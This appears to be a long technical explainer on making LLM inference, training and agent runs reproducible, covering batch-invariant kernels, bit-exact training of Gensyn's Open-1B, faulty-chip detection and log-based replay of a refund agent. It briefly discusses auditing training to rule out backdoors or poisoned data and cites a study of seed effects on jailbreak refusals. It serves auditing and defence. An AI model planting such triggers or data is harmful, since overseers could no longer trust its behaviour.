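### What repeatable answers cost

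The first batch-invariant server was slow. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens on one GPU in 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With batch-invariant kernels, the same task took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to attention. The company had made little effort to optimise these kernels.

Gond and colleagues object that such kernels slow down every request even when only a few need a repeatable answer. With eleven requests in progress, SGLang normally generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

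Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. The server generates, say, 32 tokens in whatever batch is running, then runs them through the model again in a pass of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. Most standard kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, so this second pass gives the same result every time. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the cached data with data from the check, because data left from the fast pass could change a later token. Each check yields at least one final token, so generation can't get stuck.

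In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second. Its overhead depends on how many tokens it checks at once. It had to regenerate about 7 per cent of its output when checking 32 tokens at a time and about 46 per cent when checking 256, but very short checks use the GPU inefficiently. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. Users can choose determinism for individual requests, but the text then arrives in bursts because the server holds it back until it passes the check.

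*CoRun* (2026) also relies on kernels giving the same results when the batch shape is constant, so it pads batches to keep their shape fixed. It reports a slowdown of up to 36.2 times from batch-invariant matrix multiplication, whereas Thinking Machines Lab lost 20 per cent, so the slowdown evidently depends a great deal on the size of the matrices.

Xin and colleagues report that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but that serving software picks the kernel and its settings anew for each batch. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM avoid this by using one conservative kernel per operation, which is slower. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and freezes the few values through which the batch affects the choice. For the attention kernel on Llama 3.1 70B, the selection rule involves 8,076 values, and freezing 3 of them is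 enough. An automatic search then finds good settings for the expected traffic in 10 to 20 minutes.

Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes. With every request deterministic, it had a lower median delay than LLM-42 had with 2 per cent of requests deterministic. LLM-42 was up to 2.6 per cent faster at processing long documents in bulk when no more than a fifth of the requests needed determinism. These comparisons need independent confirmation, because Detent's developers ran them on their own adaptation of LLM-42. Their planned check of that adaptation failed, and they revised the check after seeing the data. They also found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the newer version they used as in the version LLM-42 used, so part of Gond and colleagues' objection is out of date.

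Detent is fast, but the operator has to save its frozen values along with the model and software versions, because those values affect the rounding. She also has to retune them when the traffic changes. In one test, settings tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long on long documents.

Both main open-source servers now offer batch invariance as a built-in option. In vLLM, the feature is still in beta, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. An operator turns it on by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation onwards), some AMD Instinct models and Intel GPUs. The developers have tested it on about twenty model families, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order, except for a few unusual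 layer sizes that it doesn't yet support.

Researchers disagree about how well these modes work. *Vosti* (2026) requires bitwise identical logits at every position of the answer, and it reports mismatches in the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang. Xin and colleagues found no failures in either at temperature zero, but SGLang's mode failed their tests of seeded answers in mixed batches. Unlike Xin and colleagues, *Vosti* also varied how the server splits long prompts and whether it reads a token as part of the prompt or generates it. Operators who depend on these modes should test them with their own models and settings.

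### More GPUs, or different ones

A server that passes every test of batch invariance may still give a different answer after the operator moves the model from two GPUs to four. Large models often use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold part of every layer's weights. For some layers this means that each GPU computes part of a sum, and the machines then add the parts. With eight terms, one GPU adds all eight in a row, while two GPUs add four each and combine the totals. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, always add in pairs, then pairs of pairs:

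((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈))

The order of addition stays the same whether one GPU computes the whole expression, two compute half each, or four compute a pair each. The researchers ran competition problems through Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds, in 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. The standard software gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87, and adding the pairwise sums reduced it to 1. Using both made answers take 22 to 63 per cent longer.

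Different types of GPU present a deeper problem because even their elementary arithmetic differs. Tensor cores, the units that give modern GPUs most of their speed in matrix multiplication, round intermediate results in undocumented ways that change from one generation to the next. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, so that rounding differences seldom change the model's choice. Cooper and colleagues later built ReproFuse to remove the differences entirely in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that account for most of the computation. It avoids tensor cores and uses ordinary multiply-add instructions, whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit, and it adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the problem.

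They compared three types of GPU (A100, L40S and H100) at temperature zero. With standard software, 31 to 100 per cent of problems got a different text on at least one GPU, depending on the model and the benchmark. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51 per cent. With ReproFuse, only one problem diverged, because of the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, it does not use tensor cores, the H100's chief advantage, and it ran most layers faster on the L40S than on the H100. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach gives identical bits on chips from different manufacturers.

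### Agreement between sampler and trainer

Rounding differences can also ruin a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Usually a fast server such as vLLM generates the answers, while separate training software recomputes the probability of each token. Both use the same weights, but with different kernels and numbers of GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs computed exactly the same probability for between 1.0 and 47.7 per cent of tokens. The trainer therefore adjusts the weights using answers that come, in effect, from a slightly different model.

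One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the server's. If the server gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.48, the weight is 0.96. The other is to make the trainer and server compute exactly the same probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab tested both on mathematics problems. A run with neither remedy collapsed partway through, but either remedy alone was enough to keep training stable.

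Exact agreement between server and trainer may improve results. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school problems with a server on four GPUs. The model ended up solving 73 per cent of them when server and trainer agreed exactly, 68 per cent with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60 per cent with standard software. Xin and colleagues tested a small reasoning model and saw its average reward fall from 0.733 to 0.436 with the ordinary setup. With bit-identical results, the reward reached 0.843 at 1.18 times the cost per token. They ran each setup only once and chose a training recipe already known to collapse, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

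### Testing a server

An operator who wants to know whether her server repeats itself should change one thing at a time and save both the tokens and their probabilities:

| Change | If the probabilities differ, suspect |
|---|---|
| nothing (the same batch twice) | atomic adds, or a hidden change in the prompt |
| the load: how many other requests run, and how long they are | kernels, or a choice of kernel, that depend on the batch |
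| the request's place in the batch, and how much of its prompt is in the cache | kernels that depend on position, or separate handling of cached tokens |
| the number of GPUs | the order in which the GPUs add their parts |
| the type of GPU | tensor-core rounding, or different kernels for each type |

The comparison should stop at the first token that differs, because after that the model is processing different text. Comparing tokens alone can require many runs to find a difference. In the Feynman test, only 8 answers in 1,000 took the rarer branch at the first split, so a tester would need about 370 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Comparing probabilities reveals differences even when the tokens match. Xin and colleagues compare the exact bits of the first 16 output probabilities in 26 situations. The ordinary version of vLLM failed only 2 of the 23 that applied to one of their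 models, so a shorter test could easily have missed both failures.

Checking the first row of the table can save a tester from a false conclusion. For example, the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for that reason alone.

A customer of a hosted model can't carry out most of these tests because she can't control the server load, the batch, the cache contents, the kernels, or the number and type of GPUs. She can set the prompt and the temperature, and the seed if the vendor accepts one. She can also send the same request many times and count the different answers, but she can't tell whether a change came from the load, new hardware or a different model.

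Fu and colleagues suggest using token probabilities, if the vendor returns them, to estimate how sensitive an answer is without repeating the request. For example, if the first token of yesterday's refund decision had a probability of 0.51 and the next most likely token had 0.48, the decision could have been different if the server had been busier.

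## Repeating a training run

A rounding difference seldom changes the next token a model generates, but during training even a difference in the last digit carries over to later steps through the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Repeating a run exactly therefore requires every operation to be identical through tens of thousands of steps on many GPUs.

Someone who rebuilds a model from everything its developer released may still get different weights. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), this can happen even in the most open class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, in which the developer releases 17 components, including the raw training data and intermediate snapshots. But Hatta also describes 2022 work in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. They divided the causes of variation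 into software randomness, such as the shuffling of the data, and hardware effects, such as the order of addition. They recorded the random values of one run and fed them into the next, and they patched the GPU operations whose results varied.

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn aimed to let anyone repeat any step of the model's training on a different kind of machine and get the same bits. The model was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six servers of eight. Gensyn published the data, the training code and a snapshot from every hundredth step.

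### What the seed leaves open

Open-1B used a single seed, 42, for its whole training run, but a fixed seed does little by itself to make a run repeatable. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the hardware, in training as in inference, and rounding can make the total depend on that order. Gensyn's RepOps library imposes the same order on all hardware. In some places, Open-1B instead adds integers, which gives the same total in any order because nothing is rounded. Its linear layers multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers, and one of the attention gradients accumulates in 64-bit fixed point, which stores numbers as integers with an implied decimal point.

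Compilers introduce another difference. Neural networks constantly compute a × b + c, and a chip can do this in one fused instruction, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 if the chip rounds only at the end. If it first rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02, the answer is zero. Whether the operations are fused depends on the compiler, so RepOps disables fusion on all hardware.

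Even an average can differ between machines. To average three numbers, an ordinary processor divides their sum by 3 and rounds the result correctly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies the sum by a rounded value of 1/3. With three significant digits, 8 ÷ 3 is 2.67, but 8 × 0.333 is 2.66. Open-1B avoids this mismatch by always multiplying by a reciprocal computed beforehand.

Very small numbers, below about 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format, are slow to process, and Apple's GPUs treat them as zero. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero on every machine. This follows the general policy of Donaghy and colleagues, who built Open-1B, of making all machines behave like the least capable one.

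Reproducible training needs a different kind of random number generator. The usual kind keeps a running position, and on a GPU thousands of parallel lanes draw numbers at once, so the number a particular weight gets depends on how the GPU has divided the work. RepOps computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i, so the millionth number is always the same, whichever lane computes it. Open-1B uses randomness only for its initial weights and the order of its data. It doesn't use dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, or stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random and is the standard remedy for instability in low-precision training.

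With ordinary loading software, the order of the data depends on the number of GPUs. If a node breaks down and the engineers continue with the other five, the remaining GPUs may combine the examples into different batches. Open-1B instead uses one sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, determined only by the seed and the lists of files. If there are R GPUs, GPU number r takes every window whose position m satisfies m mod R = r. With 48 GPUs, window 130 goes to GPU 34. With 24, it goes to GPU 10, but the model still reads it in the same step. The program seeds the shuffling of each source with a hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash function would have changed the order between runs, because it gives a different result each time the program starts, so the developers had to use a standard hash function, SHA-256, instead.

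Finally, the 48 GPUs have to add up their gradients. NVIDIA's communication library does so in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Its result agrees with a plain sum on one device to about one part in 10¹¹, which is ample for training but no use for comparing bits. Open-1B separates moving the numbers from adding them. Within a node, the GPUs first exchange their pieces, and each GPU then adds the pieces it has received in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7. Across the six nodes, the addition goes in pairs:

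((n₁ + n₂) + (n₃ + n₄)) + (n₅ + n₆)

### One cluster step on one machine

An auditor with a single machine can repeat a step of the cluster by having the machine do each GPU's work in turn. In the main part of the run, a step covers 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each GPU processes 24 of them, in six micro-batches of four. The auditor's machine loads the weights and optimiser values from just before the step and then proceeds as follows:

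1. It computes the gradients for GPU 0's six micro-batches, one after another, and adds a sixth of each to a running total.
2. It does the same for GPU 1 and adds the result to GPU 0's, then continues through GPU 7. Multiplying the sum by 1/8 gives the average gradient of the first node.
3. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the node averages in the pairs shown above.
4. It multiplies the total by 1/6 and passes it to the optimiser, which updates the weights.
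5. It computes a hash of the new state, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, and compares it with the published one.

Memory is the main difficulty. A full set of gradients takes 6.4 GB at 4 bytes per weight, so six node averages would take about 38 GB. The program adds each pair as soon as both sets are ready and moves waiting totals to disk, so memory only has to hold the two sets being added.

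The auditor also needs to know the layout of the original cluster. The number of GPUs does not affect the order of the data, but it does affect how the gradient sums are grouped, so even on a laptop the program has to group them as they were grouped on six nodes of eight GPUs.

Judging by the speed of a full node, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step that took the cluster 28 seconds. The published snapshots are 100 steps apart, so the auditor may have to repeat up to 99 earlier steps to reach the one she wants. The developers repeated some steps themselves, because engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which started from an earlier snapshot. They used the hashes of the repeated steps to check every restart, which is an easier test than an audit on different hardware.

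### What exactness costs

Donaghy and colleagues measured how many tokens per second different software could process with the same model and data:

| Software | One node | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

They estimate that a reproducible run takes about five times as long as one in optimised PyTorch, the standard training software. This figure is for six nodes, excludes hashing, and compares 8-bit arithmetic in RepOps with 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch. When both use 16 bits, PyTorch is 12.2 times as fast on one node and 8.8 times as fast on six. The gap is smaller on six nodes partly because PyTorch spends more of its time waiting for a slow network, so it might shrink less on a cluster with a faster one.

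Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step, over a fifth of the total, because the program first copies the state out of the GPUs. With hashing included, as in the released run, PyTorch is 6.7 times as fast as the program. The developers hope to eliminate most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The model's quality also suffered. To save time, the developers trained with 8-bit integers, and by the end the training loss had drifted about 0.2 away from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version, so the typical probability given to the correct next token differed by a factor of about 1.2. The slowdown also limited Open-1B to a tenth of the training tokens of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo. A company that trains on tens of thousands of GPUs is unlikely to accept such a slowdown for a whole run.

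### How far "fully auditable" goes

Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first fully auditable open-source language model. If every hash matches, the disclosed data and code produced the weights, and no undisclosed examples were added during training. Earlier checks on training could give only probabilities, so they might miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger), which may need only a few examples.

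However, the paper calls RepOps proprietary. If auditors can run the library but can't read or replace it, a match shows only that the library gives consistent results. The developers have published the main rounding rules, so an outsider could try to write an independent version. Agreement between the two versions would be much better evidence.

Checking the whole run is also beyond any one auditor, because a single H100 would need about 2.4 years. The developers therefore propose that many people each certify a few steps, but this needs coordination. If volunteers pick steps at random, they will need about 960,000 checks to cover every step, nearly 12 times as many as if someone assigns the steps.

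Even a complete audit would not show that the recipe was good. The data contains 332 million documents, far more than anyone can read. If someone had planted harmful text in one of the public collections before Gensyn downloaded it, every hash would still match. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit does not remove biases, and claim only that it makes certain where they could have come from. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, likewise leaves harmful data out of scope if it was on record from the start. Open-1B's audit also covers only pretraining, whereas an assistant like the shop's is trained further before customers use it.

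### Exactness on one kind of machine

Most developers only need a cluster to repeat its own results bit for bit, which is much easier than reproducing them on a laptop. According to Hatta, PyTorch's guidance describes training as repeatable on a given platform and software release with the right settings, but does not guarantee identical bits across processors and GPUs.

Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *DASH* that companies increasingly train deterministically as standard practice, because it helps them diagnose unstable runs and measure the effects of design changes. The developers of Open-1B had to diagnose such a run. After about 2,000 steps, the gradients in the first part of the network grew to over a thousand while the rest trained normally. The developers replaced one component at a time, including the attention program, the data sampler and the learning rate, until the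 problem stopped. The cause was the routine that converts weights to 8-bit integers. When training is deterministic, an engineer doing this kind of search knows that a change in the outcome comes from the component she replaced and not from numbers being added in a different order.

Most training operations can be made deterministic with little loss of speed, because a training batch is usually large enough for each core to compute entire sums by itself. The exception is the backward pass of attention, which computes its gradients. Each core processes one block of the text but contributes to the gradients of many other blocks, so several cores have to add to the same total. By default they use atomic adds, in whatever order they finish. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has a deterministic mode in which the cores add in a fixed order. The waiting reduces the throughput of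 the backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent.

Qiang and colleagues found that much of this waiting comes from the schedule. Suppose three cores each have to contribute to three totals, A, B and C. If all three start with A, the second core waits for the first and the third waits for the second. If they start in different places, none has to wait:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | A | B | C |
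| Core 2 | B | C | A |
| Core 3 | C | A | B |

Cores 1, 3 and 2 always add their contributions to total A in that order. The result is deterministic because the order never changes, even though it isn't numerical.

In a language model each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so some cores have much less to do than others. The researchers' schedule for this case gives each core a long job and a short one. In their idealised model of a GPU, it takes little more than half the time of the FlashAttention-3 schedule when there are many cores and many attention heads. In tests on NVIDIA H800 GPUs, their schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. The 37.9 per cent loss and the 1.28-times speedup are both maxima for one operation, so determinism should slow a whole training step by less.

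Exact repetition already works for models much larger than Open-1B, at least over short stretches. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

### Finding a faulty chip

A damaged chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Because the chips in a training run add their gradients together, the error reaches every copy of the weights by the next step, and engineers can't tell from the weights which chip caused it.

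If training is deterministic, engineers can load a snapshot, repeat the suspicious step and compare the bits. Healthy chips of the same type give the same result, so rounding cannot explain a mismatch. Engineers can then identify the faulty chip by repeating each chip's share of the work on another chip. Without determinism, harmless differences appear everywhere and can hide a small hardware error. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's developers estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of the largest of their first Gemini models every week or two. They used deterministic replay to isolate incorrect computations, scanned idle machines for faults and kept spare machines ready.

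Silent data corruption remains a problem in training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the companies that have raised it. The study had to simulate faults because researchers can rarely train on hardware they know is defective. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the errors that look worst at first are not always the most harmful. Some fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. An engineer who relies on unusual loss values to detect errors may therefore miss the most harmful ones.

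*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to find faulty chips without making the whole run deterministic. Large runs keep many copies of the model, each processing different data. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, every GPU had 127 others in equivalent positions. SCOUT periodically gives equivalent GPUs the same small piece of work, with the same input and random values, and compares short signatures of their results. It flags any GPU that disagrees with a strict majority. The training job stays in memory during the check, so the heat and memory load that may have triggered the fault are still present, unlike in a test on an idle machine. SCOUT also uses clean checks to certify snapshots, so engineers don't restart from a corrupted one.

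The method works only if the fault recurs while the check runs. If a chip made a single mistake last Tuesday and has worked correctly since, comparing it with its neighbours today won't reveal the mistake. To find it, engineers would have to replay Tuesday's steps exactly.

### Running the same recipe twice

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of one small difference between training runs, which helps show what a developer loses by following the same recipe again without reproducing the run exactly. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions on identical data with every source of randomness fixed. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes.

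Two networks can have quite different weights and still be much the same solution, so the researchers needed a better comparison than the distance between weights. They measured the barrier, which is how far the loss rises on a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

B = max [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)], for α between 0 and 1

Here L is the training loss, and θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two networks. For example, a network with one weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² has zero loss at both w = 1 and w = −1. Halfway between them, at w = 0, the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. The height of the barrier indicates whether the two networks ended in the same valley of the loss (near zero) or in different valleys (high).

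Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. Equally small changes made after 0.5 per cent of the training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. Reordering a network's neurons does not change the function it computes, so the researchers also reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers remained, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still lower the barriers. Wider and shallower networks were less sensitive to the changes, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but all of them were still affected.

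The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially the way an error in the logistic map does, and sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. A rounding difference in the first few steps can lead to a different model, while one late in a long run may have little effect. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for small vision models, but sometimes made it less stable for two language models, BERT and OLMo.

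Several research groups have studied how the seed affects language models by repeating the whole of pretraining with different seeds. MultiBERTs and PolyPythias are two of the resulting model families, and DataDecide includes three runs of a one-billion-weight model on each of 25 training datasets. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that models differing only in their seed reach nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree on individual predictions, and can also differ on measures of bias. In one study of BERT models, however, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed. Few groups have the computing power for such comparisons at larger sizes. In one set of ten runs with 7 billion weights, each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

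In one test, fixing the seed made repeated training runs only slightly more alike in behaviour. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its own seed, with bit-identical initial weights and the same data in the same order, but without forcing the GPUs to be deterministic. After the same safety training, the rates at which models refused particular prompts correlated at 0.985 between models that shared one pretraining run, 0.844 between runs from the same seed, and 0.814 between runs from different seeds. Compared with using different seeds, sharing a seed raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did. The reruns cover only one model of modest size, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

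Models trained with the same recipe should behave similarly on average, but they may differ in particular cases. If the vendor of the shop's assistant retrains it from scratch on the same data, the operator can expect a similar overall error rate. But the new assistant may handle yesterday's message differently, so she should repeat her tests even if the vendor says the recipe hasn't changed. If the vendor instead repeats the run bit for bit, she gets the same model and her old test results still apply, but they don't show how other models from the same recipe would behave.

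The same sensitivity limits what a researcher can learn from one exact replay. Suppose she removes one document from the start of the training data and repeats everything else exactly. The two final models will probably disagree on many questions, but changing a single weight at that point might have caused just as much disagreement. To measure the document's effect, she has to train with and without it, using several seeds for each, and compare the averages.

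## Replaying an agent's run from its records

The operator of the refund assistant rents its model from a vendor, so she cannot change the kernels that run it or repeat its training. She can still replay yesterday's run exactly, because the agent's program receives the model's answers as text and can save them as they arrive. To replay the run, she restarts the program and gives it the saved answer each time it would call the model or a tool.

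A boundary is a point where the program makes such a call, reads the clock or draws a random number, since the result comes from outside the program. Between boundaries, ordinary code builds the prompts, interprets the answers and decides what to do next. This code runs again during a replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same division and treats the model call as the only input that a replay cannot recompute.

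### A refund run and its log

Suppose that on 2 May a customer asked, "Is it too late to return order 1182?" The shop accepts returns for 14 days, and the agent granted a refund that she hadn't requested. Its log has three entries:

| Position | Boundary | Request | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model | the shop's rules and the customer's message | look up order 1182 |
| 2 | database | order 1182 | kettle, £40, delivered 20 April |
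| 3 | model | the same text, the order, and "delivered 12 days ago" | refund £40 |

The run ends there, and a separate program pays the refund.

In a replay, the agent's program starts from the snapshot and builds its first request to the model. The replay software returns the model's answer from the log, "look up order 1182". When the program queries the database, it gets the recorded order, even if the shop has since changed or deleted it. After the third answer, the program again arrives at a refund of £40. The operator can pause the program at any line to see, for instance, which of the customer's notes went into the prompt, and can repeat the replay as often as she likes without paying for a model call.

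### Matching each request to its answer

The replay software has to match each request to its recorded answer. The simplest way is by position, so that the third request gets the third answer. Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) counts separately for each boundary, so the log above would contain model[1], database[1] and model[2]. If the program calls the model a third time, the lookup fails and the replay stops. But counting calls doesn't reveal that the program has sent a different request, or that it has called the database before the model.

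Matching by content detects when a request has changed. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores each model answer under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. But a hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests. If an agent checks an order twice and the database answers "packed" and then "shipped", only the answers' positions in the record show which came first. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that checks both position and content.

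The software usually puts requests into a standard form before comparing them, so that harmless differences, such as the order of the data fields, don't count. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns against removing other differences just to get a better score. A changed account number, for example, usually matters.

### Strict and permissive replay

In strict mode, the software stops at the first request that differs from the log. In permissive mode, it sends an unmatched request to the live model or tool and continues. ActiveGraph offers both and uses permissive mode by default when it loads a run. SymTrace always stops at a mismatch and doesn't search further down the log for a better match.

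The refund agent's program calculates "delivered 12 days ago" from the clock, and nobody recorded the clock reading. If the operator replays the run on 9 May, the third request contains "delivered 19 days ago" instead. A strict replay stops there and reports the difference. A permissive replay sends the changed request to the live model, which will probably refuse the refund because the order is past the 14-day limit. The replay then finishes without an error, so the operator may not realise that the last step was a rerun and may conclude that the agent never made the mistake.

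She can fix this by logging the clock reading as a fourth entry. ActiveGraph instead requires the program to take the time from the recorded event. It also forbids the program from drawing its own random numbers, contacting the outside world except through logged calls, or relying on shared data that changes between steps. Nothing enforces these rules when a developer writes the code, and a program that breaks them works normally the first time. A developer should therefore run a strict replay soon after each change to the program, because a missing input can't be recorded after an incident.

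A mismatch shows that the program has departed from the record, but not how much the departure matters. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, mail, payment and music apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an older collection, using fresh copies of the apps and without calling the model. A run passed if two replays both reproduced the original printed text, database changes and test result.

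With the declared settings, including the seed, 42 of the 71 runs passed. Of the other 29, 25 stopped because the expiry time of a login token differed. AppWorld draws that time at random, so the random generator must also be in the right position during replay. When the researchers reset the generator before every step, 68 runs passed. Among the 24 runs of at least 20 steps, the number that passed rose from 4 to 21.

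Most of the mismatches in the tokens were harmless. When Liu and Lu let the code continue past them, 24 of the 25 runs ended with the original database changes and test result, and the other ran out of time. But the other 4 of the 29 runs printed the right text and got the right test result while leaving different rows in the phone app's database. An operator who compares only the printed text would therefore reject many good replays and accept a few bad ones.

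### Conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues give four conditions under which a replay follows the original run:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same.
2. Between boundaries, the program is deterministic.
3. The log contains every outside influence on the program's state, including model answers, tool results and the order in which concurrent parts ran.
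4. The software checks each request's position and content before it returns the recorded answer.

Write sₖ for the program's state when it makes request k, aₖ for the recorded answer, and P for the code that runs until the next request q:

(qₖ₊₁, sₖ₊₁) = P(sₖ, aₖ)

The first state is the same by the first condition. If state k is the same and the program gets the same answer, P produces the same next request and the same next state, so every later step is the same. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proves a result of this kind for any log whose events a fixed rule applies in a fixed order. The formula uses only the model's recorded answers, so the model doesn't have to be deterministic.

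A successful replay of the refund run proves that the program, given the three recorded answers, builds the recorded prompts and arrives at a refund of £40. The operator can rule out, for instance, that a bug in the program changed the amount after the model answered. But the replay doesn't show how often the live model would give those answers.

The third condition is the hardest to check because a record doesn't show what is missing from it. If a developer forgets to mark a boundary in Chronicle, the call at that boundary runs live during the replay, and no check applies to it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested whether repeated runs would expose such gaps. He ran two small models on eight arithmetic cases, three times each, and then deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from every saved record. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each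 lacked the same calls. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records, since the other half came from tasks that needed no tools. All of the damaged records were caught when they were compared with a second record, which another part of the software had made as each call finished. For the refund assistant, the database's own access log could serve as the second record.

### Testing new code on an old run

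A developer who has fixed a bug wants to know whether the new code would have prevented the original mistake. Full replay can't test a fix to a tool, because it returns the tool's recorded output without running its code. Chawla and Koul address this with cut-point replay, in which the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code while the others return their recorded outputs.

In one recorded failure, the agent took the amount of a refund from the order's identifier. In the shop, it would refund £1,182 for a £40 kettle. Suppose a developer adds an upper limit to the refund tool. Cut-point replay passes the model's recorded request for £1,182 to the new tool, and the test checks that the tool refuses it. The developer can rerun this test after every later change.

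The benchmark contains 6 such failures, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. Recording added 23 microseconds per boundary, a negligible delay compared with a model call. In all 6 cases, the cut-point test rejected the faulty tool and accepted both the corrected version and a version with a harmless edit. A simpler test, which returned recorded answers at every boundary, rejected all three versions.

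Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The cut-point tests detected 51 of these changes, and the simpler test detected none. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the tests did not check. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

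These results show that the mechanism works, but they give little indication of how many bugs it would catch in practice. The researchers wrote the failures, corrections and tests together, and replaced the models with simple deterministic programs. No agent in the benchmark loops or retries. Each recording also tests only one input, so a limit of £1,000 would pass the refund test above but still allow a £900 refund for the kettle.

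The developer also has to choose carefully which boundaries to run live. Suppose the new tool refuses the refund, but the second model call returns its recorded answer, "Your refund is on its way." The test now combines two histories that could not have occurred together, and Chronicle's count of calls wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The mismatch is acceptable when checking the tool. To check the reply, the developer has to run the second model call live, so the result can vary between tests.

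### Branching from a recorded run

ActiveGraph goes further than Chronicle by computing the agent's whole working state from the event log, instead of keeping the log as a by-product. Each event records which earlier event caused it, so the operator can trace a decision back to the model call behind it. In the example supplied with the software, agents investigate three companies and produce 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Every run produces the same bytes, which is expected because all the model and tool answers in the example come from a recording.

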